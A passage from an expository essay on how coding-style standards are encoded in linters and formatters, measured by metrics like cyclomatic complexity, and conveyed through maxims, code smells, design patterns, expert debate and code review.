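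In *Auto-fix for SIM103 could be improved or add a new SIM rule?* (2023), another user reported running Ruff on a function that returned True if "not A and B" held, True if "A and B" held, and False otherwise. A person can see that A makes no difference and that the function should return B. Ruff simplified the last two branches but left the test of A in place. Its developers could add Boolean algebra to catch this, so the gap in this one rule doesn't show a limit on all rules.

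### Why formatters settled the layout of code

Reviewers used to spend a lot of time on spaces, indentation and where to put the braces. Griesemer, one of Go's designers, noted in his 2015 talk *The Cultural Evolution of gofmt* that Google's C++ style guide had about 15 pages on formatting. He calculated that if 600 engineers each spent ten minutes a day reviewing formatting, they would lose a total of 100 hours a day.

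The Go team therefore decided at the start to write a formatter, gofmt. It parses a program into a syntax tree and prints the tree with a fixed layout for each kind of node. It has no options. Griesemer's reason was that the value of a style guide is "uniformity, not perfection".

Suppose ten programmers each have a favourite code layout. If the team adopts one layout, up to nine of them lose their favourite, but all ten can read every file without adjusting to its author's habits. The team doesn't have to work out which layout is best, just as a country can choose either side of the road to drive on as long as everyone uses it.

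Programmers complained at first that gofmt didn't produce their own style. The Go project refused code in any other format, and Griesemer says the complaints gave way to acceptance and then to praise. Programmers outside the project adopted it too. The Go Blog's *go fmt your code* reported in 2013 that about 70 per cent of the packages in a survey already followed gofmt's rules. Russ Cox, a longtime leader of the Go project, gives a different main benefit in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. Once an algorithm defines the layout, other programs can edit Go code and write it back without reformatting lines they didn't need to change. Any fixed layout would bring that benefit.

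gofmt leaves some formatting choices to developers. It mostly keeps the author's line breaks, so three developers can format the same function arguments in three different ways and all pass. In *Go Experience Report regarding gofmt not being opinionated enough*, jonathaningram reports that reviewers still debate these differences, and that there are fewer debates on JavaScript projects that use a stricter formatter.

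This argument does not apply to appropriate abstraction. Even if a team agreed to put all repeated arithmetic into shared functions and everyone followed the rule, a change in sales tax would still alter the timeouts in the earlier example.

### PEP 8 and its exceptions

van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan (2001), in *PEP 8*, took a different approach with the style guide for Python's standard library, which many other projects also use. They rank consistency within a function or module above consistency within a project, and that above consistency with the guide. They also advise readers to "know when to be inconsistent", and list good reasons to ignore a guideline:

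- following it would make the code less readable, even to someone used to the guide
- the surrounding code breaks it too
- the code is older than the guideline, and nobody has another reason to change it
- the code must work with old versions of Python that lack the recommended feature

A program could apply some of these exceptions by checking, for example, when somebody last edited a line or which versions of Python a project supports. But it would need a reader's judgment to know when following a guideline makes code less readable. The exception for old code is about keeping changes small, since tidying every old line near a bug fix makes the fix harder to review.

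A formatter's developers can turn such judgment into a rule, as they have with the spacing around operators. For expressions that mix operators, van Rossum and colleagues suggest putting spaces around the ones that apply last, as in `x*x + y*y`, and tell readers to use their own judgment. gofmt chooses the spacing automatically, using the order of operations recorded in the syntax tree. It prints `a + b` with spaces but `a + b*c` without spaces around the multiplication sign.

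PEP 8 is loose partly by design. Barry Warsaw (2021), one of its authors, wrote on a Python mailing list that they had rejected changes in order to keep "some deliberate ambiguity", so that programmers could decide what suited their teams. He added that some tools apply the guide as if it were law.

PEP 8 advises against using `==` to compare a value with True or False, since `if ready:` does the same job as `if ready == True:`. Astral's *true-false-comparison (E712)* turns this advice into a check in Ruff, again with a fix marked unsafe. The check can go wrong in code that uses NumPy, a library for numerical work, where comparing an array with False using `==` gives a new array with an answer for each element. Astral's *type-comparison (E721)* gives the example of an array containing True and False, for which `== False` produces False and True. Python's identity test, `is False`, would give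 a single answer for the whole array. A comparison that looks clumsy in ordinary Python is therefore normal in NumPy code, and the linter needs the variable's type to distinguish the two cases.

### Counting branches

Some checks measure a function instead of looking for a pattern. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It treats a function as a graph in which each node is a step and each edge is a possible move from one step to the next. The formula is

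M = E − N + 2P

where E is the number of edges, N is the number of nodes and P is the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. Take this function:

```python
def shipping(weight, express):
    if weight > 20:         # node 1
        cost = 15           # node 2
    else:
        cost = 5            # node 3
    if express:             # node 4
        cost = cost * 2     # node 5
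    return cost             # node 6
```

The possible moves are 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→4, 4→5, 4→6 and 5→6. With seven edges and six nodes, M = 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. For ordinary functions, a shortcut is to count the points where the program chooses between two paths and add one.

McCabe suggested ten as a reasonable upper limit, and many linters can warn about functions that exceed a limit the team chooses. The number tracks something programmers care about. Torvalds's preferred list function has a loop and no `if`, so it scores 2, while the version he criticised scores 3. But the wrong version of `larger`, the function that returns the larger of two numbers, gets the better score. The clear version with an `if` scores 2, and the obscure one that uses arithmetic scores 1.

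Functions with equal scores can differ just as much. Both of these turn a mark into a grade:

```python
def grade(mark):
    if mark >= 70:
        return "A"
    if mark >= 60:
        return "B"
    if mark >= 50:
        return "C"
    return "F"

def grade(mark):
    if mark < 70:
        if mark < 60:
            if mark < 50:
                return "F"
            else:
                return "C"
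        else:
            return "B"
    else:
        return "A"
```

Both versions contain three choices, so both score 4, and they return the same grade for every mark. Most reviewers would accept the flat version and send back the nested one, where a reader has to work inward through three conditions and then match each `else` to its `if`. Some linters have a metric that penalises nesting, but its score would not change if somebody renamed `grade` to `process` and `mark` to `x`, which would make either version worse.

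### Getting under a limit

Limits on length have a further problem, because programmers can change the code to satisfy them. Suppose a team allows no more than six lines in a function (unrealistically few, to keep the example short), and somebody has written seven:

```python
def invoice(order):
    subtotal = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
    discount = subtotal * order.customer.discount
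    tax = (subtotal - discount) * 0.2
    total = subtotal - discount + tax
    save(order, total)
    send_email(order.customer, subtotal, discount, tax, total)
```

The quickest way to pass is to cut the function in two:

```python
def invoice(order):
    subtotal = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
    discount = subtotal * order.customer.discount
    tax = (subtotal - discount) * 0.2
    finish_invoice(order, subtotal, discount, tax)

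def finish_invoice(order, subtotal, discount, tax):
    total = subtotal - discount + tax
    save(order, total)
    send_email(order.customer, subtotal, discount, tax, total)
```

The code now has nine lines instead of seven. `finish_invoice` takes four inputs and makes sense only to someone who has just read `invoice`. Its name describes when it runs more than what it does. A thoughtful programmer might have moved the calculation into a function called `price_order`, which other code could use. A linter that counts lines would accept both solutions.

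The same trick lowers cyclomatic complexity. A function with 11 choices scores 12, which is over McCabe's limit. Splitting it into two functions, with six and five choices, gives scores of 7 and 6 without removing any choices.

Line limits have a similar loophole, since a programmer can shorten a line by shortening the names in it. Packt, reporting on a 2015 talk by the Python developer Raymond Hettinger, calls PEP 8's 79-character limit too short for many purposes, especially in indented code. Long functions and long lines are often worth a second look, so the limits can help reviewers decide what to examine. They do more harm when code must meet them before anyone will review it.

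### Which rules survived at Google

*Tricorder* (2015), by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, describes a Google system that runs linters and similar tools on each proposed change and posts the results as comments in code review. It defines an "effective false positive" as any warning that a programmer chooses not to act on, even if the warning is correct. A mistaken bug report doesn't count as one if the programmer makes the suggested change anyway because it improves readability.

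Google adopted this standard after a disappointing experience with FindBugs, a tool that looks for bugs in Java programs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 FindBugs warnings in one week in May 2009. They filed bug reports for 1,746 but fixed only 640. Many of the warnings were correct, but the bugs were not important enough to fix.

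To get into Tricorder, a check must produce warnings that are easy to understand, with a clear fix. Sadowski and colleagues give cyclomatic complexity as an example that fails this test. A programmer who learns that a function scores 14 still doesn't know what to change. Programmers should also feel that at least 90 per cent of a check's warnings point to a real issue. The issue must matter and come up occasionally but not constantly, since a pattern that appears everywhere is probably not causing real trouble.

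After a check goes live, Tricorder tracks clicks on three buttons next to its warnings:

not-useful rate = "Not useful" / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix")

If programmers click "Not useful" 8 times, "Please fix" 60 times and "Apply fix" 12 times on a check's results, its "Not useful" rate is 8/80, or 10 per cent. At that level the check goes on probation and its author has to improve it. Above 25 per cent, the Tricorder team may switch it off at once. In 2014 the overall rate was usually about 5 per cent, and the most successful checks stayed between 0 and 3 per cent.

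Style rules did well under this system. Linters accounted for 416 of the 716 "Please fix" clicks on an average day. They also provoked more objections than other tools, as the number of people who clicked each button at least once in 2014 suggests:

| Tool | What it reports | People who clicked "Please fix" | People who clicked "Not useful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linter | Style, in many languages | 18,675 | 8,316 |
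| Golint | Go style | 1,528 | 486 |
| Unused | Unused variables | 5,904 | 833 |
| ErrorProne | Likely bugs in Java | 2,638 | 206 |

For every 100 people who clicked "Please fix" on a Linter warning, about 45 clicked "Not useful" on one, compared with about 8 for ErrorProne. Linter produced about 79,000 results a day and ErrorProne about 80, which explains part of the difference, because people had many more chances to see a style warning they disliked.

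The timing of a warning mattered as well. Google lets a check stop a program from compiling only if the check concerns correctness and has no effective false positives. Google leaves style for code review. A warning about code that can never run is helpful in review, but it gets in the way of a programmer who has temporarily disabled a few lines to find a bug.

By January 2018, Tricorder was analysing about 50,000 changes a day. Each day, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times and authors applied about 3,000 automatic fixes, compared with 250 clicks on "Not useful".

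These numbers are good evidence that Google's programmers agree with the rules that survived, but weaker evidence against the rules that were dropped. People often ignore a warning they dislike without clicking anything, and according to a footnote in the later article, the 10 per cent threshold was at first chosen "somewhat arbitrarily". A more serious problem for questions of taste is that the system favours warnings that are quick to fix. A warning that a module has the wrong structure might be correct, but if it takes a week to act on, most programmers will leave it, and it will count as an effective false positive.

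### What IntelliJ's inspections required

Griffith's inspections for IntelliJ IDEA grew from an expected couple of dozen to hundreds, which shows how far people can take this approach if they keep writing rules. The code for each inspection worked much like Ruff's rule. Each one also involved half a dozen or more decisions, some of which required Griffith to consider what programmers experience while concentrating, which interruptions would help them, and how to present a fix so they would learn from it.

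Griffith wrote in *InspectionGadgets 0.0.1 released* that the first test version of his plug-in already had more than 140 new inspections. At six decisions each, that makes at least 840 decisions. An earlier post on the same forum, *An Immodest Proposal*, had offered IntelliJ's developers a list of inspections collected from commercial and open-source analysis tools. The plug-in probably grew out of that list. If so, other people had already stated many of the patterns, and the project put less unspoken taste into words for the first time than its hundreds of inspections suggest.

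The inspections in that first version also vary in how much they depend on context. One catches a test method named `setup()` where the testing framework expects `setUp()`, which is nearly always a mistake. Another flags any use of `System.out`, which prints text to the screen in Java. This is normal in a small command-line tool but usually wrong in a web server, where messages should go to a log. The syntax tree may be identical in both, so the inspection's author must guess which kind of program most users are writing or let each project decide.

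### What this leaves of idiom, minimality and abstraction

Checkable rules cover idiom best, provided the idiom is settled and fits in a few lines. The rule about returning True and False also exists for C++, as a table of patterns and replacements in LLVM's *readability-simplify-boolean-expr*. Programmers at Google can create such rules from examples with a tool called Refaster. They write the same piece of code in its unwanted and preferred forms, and the tool finds and rewrites other cases. But somebody still has to notice the idiom first and decide where it applies. Google lets individual projects turn some checks on or off, partly because advice to use a newer Java idiom is useless to a team that cannot use the library that the idiom requires. If an idiom is still forming, there may be nothing to encode yet. Cheney (2020), a well-known Go programmer, argues that people learn idiomatic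 Go by being part of a community, not from a book.

To check minimality, a program can find unused code, such as a variable that no line reads, but it cannot tell whether the code in use is needed. The earlier function `clean`, with its unrequested settings for lower case and maximum length, would pass every check for unused code as long as its body referred to both settings. To flag them, a tool would need information about the task, which automated checks of a patch's scope have to get from outside the code.

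Appropriate abstraction is the hardest quality for a program to check. A linter can easily find repeated code, including the two lines that multiply by 1.2, but the syntax tree doesn't record why either number might change. Programmers call common signs of bad abstraction "code smells", but a smell is only a reason for someone to look more closely.

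## Design maxims that need a reader's judgment

A programmer can learn from a maxim what to consider, but not how much weight to give it. "Avoid duplication" is a reason to merge two similar pieces of code, but there may be stronger reasons to keep them apart, and the maxim gives no way to compare them. An experienced programmer can use it well because she already has a sense of how much duplication is too much, but a beginner who follows it can make the code worse.

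### Merging two functions and separating them again

Suppose an online shop sends its warehouse a list of orders every morning. This Python function writes the list as text, with commas between the values:

```python
def warehouse_list(orders):
    lines = []
    for order in sorted(orders, key=lambda o: o.date):
        if order.cancelled:
            continue
        date = order.date.isoformat()
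        name = order.customer.strip()
        total = str(order.total)
        lines.append(",".join([order.id, date, name, total]))
    lines.insert(0, "id,date,name,total")
    return "\n".join(lines)
```

A second function, `accountant_list`, makes a list for the shop's accountant and contains the same ten lines. Many programmers would merge the two into one `order_list`, citing the principle "don't repeat yourself", or DRY. *Beginner's Guide To Abstraction* (Duffield, 2020) traces the principle to Andrew Hunt and David Thomas's book *The Pragmatic Programmer*.

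Later the warehouse asks for urgent orders first and for a list without prices. The accountant asks to see cancelled orders, because the shop has to refund them. For each request, a programmer adds a parameter:

```python
def order_list(orders, urgent_first=False, totals=True, cancelled=False):
    if urgent_first:
        orders = sorted(orders, key=lambda o: (not o.urgent, o.date))
    else:
        orders = sorted(orders, key=lambda o: o.date)
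    lines = ["id,date,name,total" if totals else "id,date,name"]
    for order in orders:
        if order.cancelled and not cancelled:
            continue
        values = [order.id, order.date.isoformat(), order.customer.strip()]
        if totals:
            values.append(str(order.total))
        lines.append(",".join(values))
    return "\n".join(lines)
```

The three settings allow eight combinations, and the shop uses two of them. Anyone who changes the function for the warehouse now has to check that the accountant's list still works.

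Sandi Metz, in *The Wrong Abstraction*, describes how this happens. One programmer merges some repeated code. Another gets a requirement that the merged code almost fits, feels obliged to keep it, and adds a parameter and a condition. Others do the same until nobody can follow the result. By then people are reluctant to undo the merge, because code that confusing looks as if it took a lot of work. Metz recommends copying the shared code back into every caller, using the values each caller passes to see which parts it runs, and deleting the rest. For the warehouse, this leaves:

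```python
def warehouse_list(orders):
    lines = ["id,date,name"]
    for order in sorted(orders, key=lambda o: (not o.urgent, o.date)):
        if order.cancelled:
            continue
        values = [order.id, order.date.isoformat(), order.customer.strip()]
        lines.append(",".join(values))
    return "\n".join(lines)
```

The accountant's version needs no conditions at all.

In another version of the story, the original ten lines have a bug because the comma in a customer name like "Smith, Jones & Co" pushes the total into the wrong column. A programmer would fix a single shared function once, but with two copies, the person who fixes the warehouse list may not know that the accountant's list exists. The code is identical in both stories on the day of the merge. The right choice depends on whether the warehouse and the accountant will want different things, and a programmer has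 to ask them to find out. A project's history helps a little, since it shows whether two pieces of code have changed together, but new functions have no history.

Metz's best-known sentence, "duplication is far cheaper than the wrong abstraction", is a claim about weights. Let p be the probability that the two uses will drift apart, W the cost of having merged them if they do, and D the cost of having kept two copies if they don't. Merging is the better choice if

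(1 − p) × D > p × W

If W is four times D, the programmer should merge only when p is below 20 per cent. Metz claims that W is much larger than D, but she gives no figure for either, and nobody could give a general figure for p.

Metz's readers have drawn opposite policies from the sentence. Terrible Software's *Duplication Is Not the Enemy* (2025) recommends waiting for enough examples to show what is truly common, except for narrow helpers such as formatting code, which should be shared at once. Joel Drapper calls it a grave mistake to avoid an abstraction because it might not last. He argues that programmers should use an abstraction if it fits today's needs, and that Metz objects only to keeping it after it stops fitting. Code with Jason's *Why I don’t buy “duplication is cheaper than the wrong abstraction”* warns that the saying could lead developers to poor decisions. Drapper reads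 Metz accurately, but his policy depends on a team's willingness to undo a merge, and the teams in her story were unwilling. Terrible Software's exception has a problem too, because `order_list` is arguably a formatting helper.

### Thin and thick rules

In *Rules*, the historian of science Lorraine Daston distinguishes thin rules from thick ones. Thin rules are unequivocal, like the rule that a bishop moves diagonally in chess. Thick rules come with examples, observations and exceptions. Chess books from several centuries ago explained how the bishop moves and that it is worth more than a knight. They also described when to trade it for a knight anyway, for instance when the opponent seems attached to the knight.

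"Avoid duplication" is as short as a thin rule, such as a limit on line length, but it is less clear how to apply it. Readers have to supply the examples and exceptions that a thick rule would include.

Daston argues that thin rules need a world that is already orderly, while thick rules suit one that varies a lot. The Go team made the layout of code uniform with a formatter, but no team can make its customers' future requests uniform. Daston also observes that specific rules are easy to evade. When medieval cities banned pointed shoes, shoemakers switched to buckles and rosettes. Some programmers evade limits on function length in much the same way, by cutting a function in half.

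### Code smells

The best-known guide to code that relies on the reader's judgment is the chapter on "bad smells" that Martin Fowler and Kent Beck wrote for Fowler's book *Refactoring*. Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. Fowler found it easy to explain how to refactor but hard to explain when, and he wanted something more solid than an appeal to aesthetics. Beck suggested describing the signs of trouble as smells. The second edition lists 24, including "Mysterious Name", "Long Function" and "Speculative Generality".

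Fowler and Beck refuse to give exact criteria. They write that "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition" and that readers must develop their own sense of how many lines are too many. For each smell, they give a description, some reasons and suggested cures. *Bad Smells in Code*, an earlier text of the chapter, explains in its entry on long methods (a method is a function that belongs to a class) that the distance between what a method does and how it does it matters more than its length. A reader can use that to defend a long method whose steps are obvious, or to justify breaking up a short one that needs explaining.

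Some entries include a test that most programmers can apply but no linter can. For example, values that often appear together, such as a start date and an end date, may belong in one object. To decide, the reader imagines deleting one value and asks whether the others would still make sense. An end date usually doesn't make sense without a start date.

The smells also conflict. "Shotgun Surgery" means that one change forces programmers to edit many classes, and "Divergent Change" means that one class has to change for many unrelated reasons. Gathering the scattered code in one place cures the first but, according to the chapter, can cause a little of the second. The chapter's underlying rule of thumb is to put things together that change together, and what changes together again depends on facts outside the code.

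Even this guide is weak in one place. The chapter lists duplicated code first and says readers can be sure that unifying it will improve the program. That advice was wrong for the warehouse and the accountant once their requirements had diverged.

InformIT's *Software Refactoring Workbook* calls some code smells objective, including long methods and long parameter lists, once the reader has chosen a way to count and a maximum score. But most of the difficulty is in choosing the maximum, which Fowler and Beck leave to the reader.

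### Design patterns

Design patterns are meant to include the context as well. A pattern describes a recurring design problem, the circumstances in which it arises and a solution that has worked. The form comes from the architect Christopher Alexander, whose book *A Pattern Language* applied it to towns, buildings and construction. In software, the main early collection was *Design Patterns*, by Erich Gamma and three co-authors. Ralph Johnson, one of the co-authors, ran a reading group that studied Alexander's books and reviewed the patterns during the writing, as a former member recalls in Oddly Influenced's *What got left out of software design patterns* (2022). In his introduction to Alexander's *The Origins of Pattern Theory* (1999), James Coplien credits *Design Patterns* with teaching programmers to see larger structures and to value proven solutions.

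*On the diffusion of Christopher Alexander's A Pattern Language into Software Architecture* lists the parts of an Alexandrian pattern, including a name, a context, a problem, a solution and consequences. It also gives a template in which a problem entails "forces", the considerations that a solution has to balance. An invented pattern for the shop might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
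| Name | Shared export |
| Context | A program produces similar lists for different recipients |
| Problem | Programmers have to make every correction twice |
| Forces | A forgotten copy keeps its bugs; recipients may come to want different things; settings make shared code harder to follow |
| Solution | Share only the steps that no recipient would want to change, and let each recipient's function choose the orders and columns |
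| Consequences | Fixes to the shared steps reach every list; the functions still repeat a few lines |

Following this pattern, the programmer would write a small shared function that joins values with commas and correctly handles names that contain commas, such as "Smith, Jones & Co". The code for the warehouse and the code for the accountant would each keep its own loop. This is better than merging everything or copying everything, and the programmer would not have arrived at it from "avoid duplication" alone.

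The reader still has to judge which steps no recipient would want to change, but the pattern shows what to ask and whom. It is less useful to someone who remembers only the solution. A programmer who has learned to share small steps but forgotten the forces may split up a function that has only one recipient.

### The same prime-number program, judged twice

Smells and patterns add context to maxims, but two experienced readers can still weigh the same context differently. John Ousterhout, who wrote *A Philosophy of Software Design*, and Robert Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, debated their differences between September 2024 and February 2025 and published the debate as *aposd vs clean code* (Ousterhout and Martin, 2025). They agree that good design makes code easier to understand and change, and Martin adds that the reader is the person to help most.

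Much of the debate concerns a Java program from *Clean Code* that lists the first n prime numbers. Martin adapted it from a 1982 paper by the computer scientist Donald Knuth. For each prime it has found, the program stores a multiple of that prime. To test a candidate, it raises each relevant stored multiple in steps until it reaches or passes the candidate. If a multiple equals the candidate, the candidate is not prime. For example, when the program tests 23, the multiple of 3 has already risen from 9 to 21. The program raises it to 27, skipping 23, so 3 does not divide 23.

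Martin's version has eight short methods. Three of them do the test, and in Python, with shorter names, they look roughly like this:

```python
def no_prime_divides(candidate):
    for n in range(1, len(multiples)):
        if is_multiple(candidate, n):
            return False
    return True

def is_multiple(candidate, n):
    return candidate == next_multiple(candidate, n)

def next_multiple(candidate, n):
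    while multiples[n] < candidate:
        multiples[n] += 2 * primes[n]
    return multiples[n]
```

Ousterhout's version has one method with many comments, in which the same work takes a single loop:

```python
    # Rule out the candidate if it is a multiple of an earlier prime.
    for n in range(1, last + 1):
        while multiples[n] < candidate:
            multiples[n] += 2 * primes[n]
        if multiples[n] == candidate:
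            is_prime = False
            break
```

Ousterhout calls Martin's methods entangled, meaning that a reader has to read one to understand another. The name `is_multiple` suggests a check that changes nothing, but the call changes the stored multiples, so the methods work only if the candidates never decrease. If somebody tested 23 and then 9, the stored multiple of 3 would already be 27, and the program would accept 9 as prime. Martin replied that readers can usually trust a method's name, and that the methods appear in the order the program calls them, so readers will already have seen the candidates rising by twos. He conceded that he didn't like the hidden change now that Ousterhout had pointed it out.

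*Clean Code* advises that functions "should hardly ever be 20 lines long" and should do one thing. By Martin's test, a method does more than one thing if a programmer can extract part of it into a new method that has a descriptive name and does less than the original. Ousterhout objected that anything can have a name. Martin gave the example of `clearTotals`, a method that sets two variables to zero, and said that both lines do one thing, initialization. Ousterhout asked whether one method could then initialize two unrelated objects. He also saw no benefit in replacing two obvious lines with a call. Martin agreed that code can be split too far and that the first edition gave little guidance on recognising when it has been.

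Martin and Ousterhout disagreed more about comments. *Clean Code* describes comments as failures to express something in code, and Martin uses long method names instead. One such name, `isLeastRelevantMultipleOfLargerPrimeFactor`, baffled Ousterhout's students. Ousterhout estimates that he would write five to ten times as many lines of comments as Martin for the same code. He also estimates that missing comments cause him 10 to 100 times as much trouble as incorrect ones.

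Then both of them failed to explain their code clearly. Martin could not at first work out why his own program produced primes, 18 years after writing it. He turned to Ousterhout's version and could not work that out either. He spent twenty minutes on one comment, partly because Ousterhout had written that every stored multiple was odd when the first was 4. Ousterhout had written another comment to explain why the multiples of a prime start at its square (for 7 they start at 49, because 3 and 5 already rule out 21 and 35), which Martin understood only after a long bike ride. Ousterhout admitted the mistake about odd numbers and rewrote both comments.

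Martin called Ousterhout's program much better than his own or Knuth's, but then divided it into short methods again. Ousterhout measured the result and found it three to four times slower, because Martin had split one loop into two and lost the early exit. Martin's next revision, which has four methods, fixed this. He timed it at 440 milliseconds for a million primes, against 561 for Ousterhout's. Ousterhout thought that with proper comments, Martin's first revision would be about as easy to read as his own version, and that a poll of readers would be split.

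### Rules, weights or readers

They share most of their rules. Both want to divide code into parts and avoid entanglement, and both accept comments where code isn't obvious. Martin attributes their dispute over method length to a disagreement about the "relative weighting" of decomposition and entanglement.

Some of the difference in weights comes from different beliefs about facts. Suppose that trusting a true comment saves ten minutes of reading code, but trusting a false one wastes two hours. Trusting comments then saves time overall as long as fewer than about 8 per cent are false. Ousterhout says he rarely meets incorrect comments, while Martin says bad ones have burned him often, so each may be right about the code he has worked on. Somebody could settle this for a particular project by checking a sample of its comments. Their third topic was test-driven development, in which programmers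 write each test before the code that passes it. Ousterhout said only data on outcomes could resolve that disagreement, and that he knew of none.

They also imagine different readers. Martin pictures a team that knows its system well and can understand a method from its name and inputs. Ousterhout wants even a reader in a hurry to guess correctly. Martin accepts that code for outsiders often needs comments, which brings him much closer to Ousterhout. But their different readers don't explain the whole disagreement, since anyone can understand the two lines that set variables to zero, and the two men still disagreed about whether to give them their own method.

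Measurements of method length help only a little. Chowdhury et al. (2022) found that methods of up to 24 lines of source code tend to be easier to maintain, and that longer ones usually need more maintenance than methods that programmers have split into shorter helpers. This supports Martin's argument against very long functions, but not a preference for three lines over fifteen. Ousterhout's method has about 25 lines without comments and blank lines, which is close to the threshold.

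### What maxims are good for

The exchange is also good evidence for maxims. Ousterhout's idea of entanglement drew attention to a hidden change that Martin had published without comment and came to dislike once he saw it. Neither man could have settled the matter by counting lines. The term also let Martin say that he cared about entanglement but thought the benefits of small methods outweighed it, which is a much more useful disagreement than "I find this ugly". He says he has since worked several of Ousterhout's ideas into the second edition of *Clean Code*.

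Maxims can speed up teaching in a similar way. When a method mostly uses another class's data, a reviewer can write "feature envy" on the pull request. A junior programmer can look up the term, find an explanation and a suggested fix, and recognise the next case alone. Ousterhout reports that students in his design class write comments fairly well within a few weeks, but this is his impression as their teacher, and he had no comparison group who learned without his advice.

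A maxim's emphasis also has to suit its readers. Martin explains that in 2008 he wanted to break programmers' habit of writing enormous functions. One-sided advice can help readers who all make the same mistake, but a reader who already writes short functions needs to know when to stop. Ousterhout's main complaint is that Martin's book argued strongly for short functions and barely mentioned that they can be too short.

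### How far experts agree

Fowler and Beck put informed intuition above metrics, which raises the question of whether informed people share the same intuitions. Mäntylä's *Bad Smells in Software* (2003) was an early attempt to study smells empirically and compare them with code metrics. Later research at a Finnish software company found that developers disagreed about which smells the same code had, and that metrics only partly matched their views.

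*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, which asked about preferences. In it, 73 people with a background in software engineering compared 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ along one of four axes. Three people rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option. The researchers measured disagreement as the average difference between two people's ratings of a pair. For ratings of 5, 1 and 1, the differences are 4, 4 and 0, which average 2.67.

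| Axis | How the two programs differ | Pairs | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commenting | Few or many comments | 765 | 1.93 |
| Modularity | Few or many separate functions | 706 | 1.81 |
| Complexity | How time or memory use grows with the input | 1,030 | 1.67 |
| Readability | A score based on features such as line length and loops | 442 | 1.49 |

The overall average difference is 1.74. Two rolls of a fair die differ by 1.94 on average, so the experts' ratings on commenting agreed hardly more than random ratings would. The comparison is rough, because people don't use all six ratings equally often. If they had mostly chosen 0 or 5, independent ratings would differ by up to 2.5 on average, and the same result would indicate some agreement. Mokhova and colleagues chose not to report a standard measure of agreement because they regard the preferences as subjective.

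The study probably makes experts look more divided than they would be on a real project. Participants rated about one pair every 40 seconds and knew nothing about who would maintain the code. The heavily commented programs also don't represent good commenting. The researchers had a language model add comments to existing programs, and in their example the comments mostly restate the code, like a note that the function returns 0 if n is 1, which Ousterhout and Martin would both delete. Participants could also disagree because their tastes are steady but opposite, in which case each person's choices might be quite predictable.

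The researchers then tested whether language models apply the preferences they state. They asked 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and separately between two programs that fitted those descriptions. GPT-5 mini's two choices matched 25 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 27 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash's 35 per cent, all worse than guessing. A model may therefore endorse a maxim but prefer code that goes against it. Some smaller models' choices matched 80 per cent of the time or more, but largely because the models kept picking the same letter when the researchers swapped the options.

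Five models also rated the pairs on the experts' scale. GPT-5 mini came closest to the experts' overall spread of ratings, but on individual pairs it was 1.85 points away from their average. That figure is not comparable with the experts' 1.74, which is the distance between two experts' ratings.

Mokhova and colleagues examined 20 complexity pairs on which at least one expert disagreed with GPT-5 mini, to find out why the ratings differed. The model and some experts had assumed facts that the problem did not state. In one case the model favoured the program that was faster on average, while an expert might care more about the slowest case. Two people can follow the maxim "prefer the faster program" and still choose different code because they expect different inputs.

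## How examples and review convey a standard

Programmers can often work out how much weight to give a maxim by reading particular pieces of code, especially when someone experienced comments on them. How much they learn from a piece of code depends on how they come across it.

### From one example to repeated review

Suppose a newcomer at an online shop has to write a function that fetches an invoice from the database. A colleague suggests an existing function as a model:

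```python
def load_user(user_id):
    row = db.fetch("users", user_id)
    if row is None:
        raise UserNotFound(user_id)
    return User(row)
```

`None` is Python's value for "nothing", and `raise` stops the function and reports an error. This exemplar conveys many choices at once, including some that the colleague would never think to mention, such as the word `load` in the name. But the newcomer can't see which of them matter. She copies most of them and changes one, and her colleague changes it back:

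```python
# before
def load_invoice(invoice_id):
    row = db.fetch("invoices", invoice_id)
    if row is None:
        return None
    return Invoice(row)

# after
def load_invoice(invoice_id):
    row = db.fetch("invoices", invoice_id)
    if row is None:
        raise InvoiceNotFound(invoice_id)
    return Invoice(row)
```

The two versions differ in one line, so she now knows what the objection was, but not how far it extends. Next week she has to write `find_coupon`, which looks up a discount code that a customer has typed in, and she can't tell from the example whether that function should raise an error too.

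A reason would help her decide. Her colleague might write, "Every order has an invoice, so a missing one means our data is damaged. If we return None, the program will fail later, somewhere harder to trace." The comment doesn't mention coupons, but she can work out from it that `find_coupon` can return `None`, because customers mistype discount codes every day and no data is damaged.

Repeated review teaches a newcomer when a problem is worth fixing. Over several months, the same colleague sends back a `return None` in the billing code but accepts one in a script that somebody will run once and delete. The colleague also learns from each pull request what the newcomer has misunderstood, whereas the physicists Collins studied did not know which details their visitors lacked.

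### Three accepted patches

Bare examples are weakest when they all resemble one another. Suppose a contributor reads a project's history to find out what its maintainer wants, and finds three patches (small sets of edits):

| Patch | Lines changed | Modules touched | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1 | Accepted |
| B | 25 | 1 | Accepted |
| C | 8 | 1 | Accepted |

The rules "keep patches under 30 lines" and "touch one module only" both fit all three patches. A hundred more patches like these would not help the contributor choose between the two rules. Then she finds that the maintainer also accepted patch D, which changed 80 lines in one module. That rules out the 30-line limit. A rejected patch with 80 lines in three modules would not have helped her choose, because it breaks both rules.

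Patch D doesn't prove that the maintainer cares about modules, since he might accept anything that works. To find out, the contributor needs to see a rejected patch, ideally one that touched two modules but was otherwise like the accepted ones.

The choice of example affects how many possible rules it eliminates. Suppose patches A, B and C share ten features, such as being short, touching one module and including tests. The maintainer may require any combination of the ten, or none, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. If he accepts a patch that lacks k of the features, he can't require any of those k, and 2^(10−k) rules remain. If he rejects it for lacking something he requires, he must require at least one of the k, and 1,024 − 2^(10−k) rules remain.

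| Next patch | Possible rules left |
|---|---|
| Accepted, with all ten features | 1,024 |
| Accepted, lacking one | 512 |
| Accepted, lacking five | 32 |
| Rejected, lacking one | 512 |
| Rejected, lacking five | 992 |

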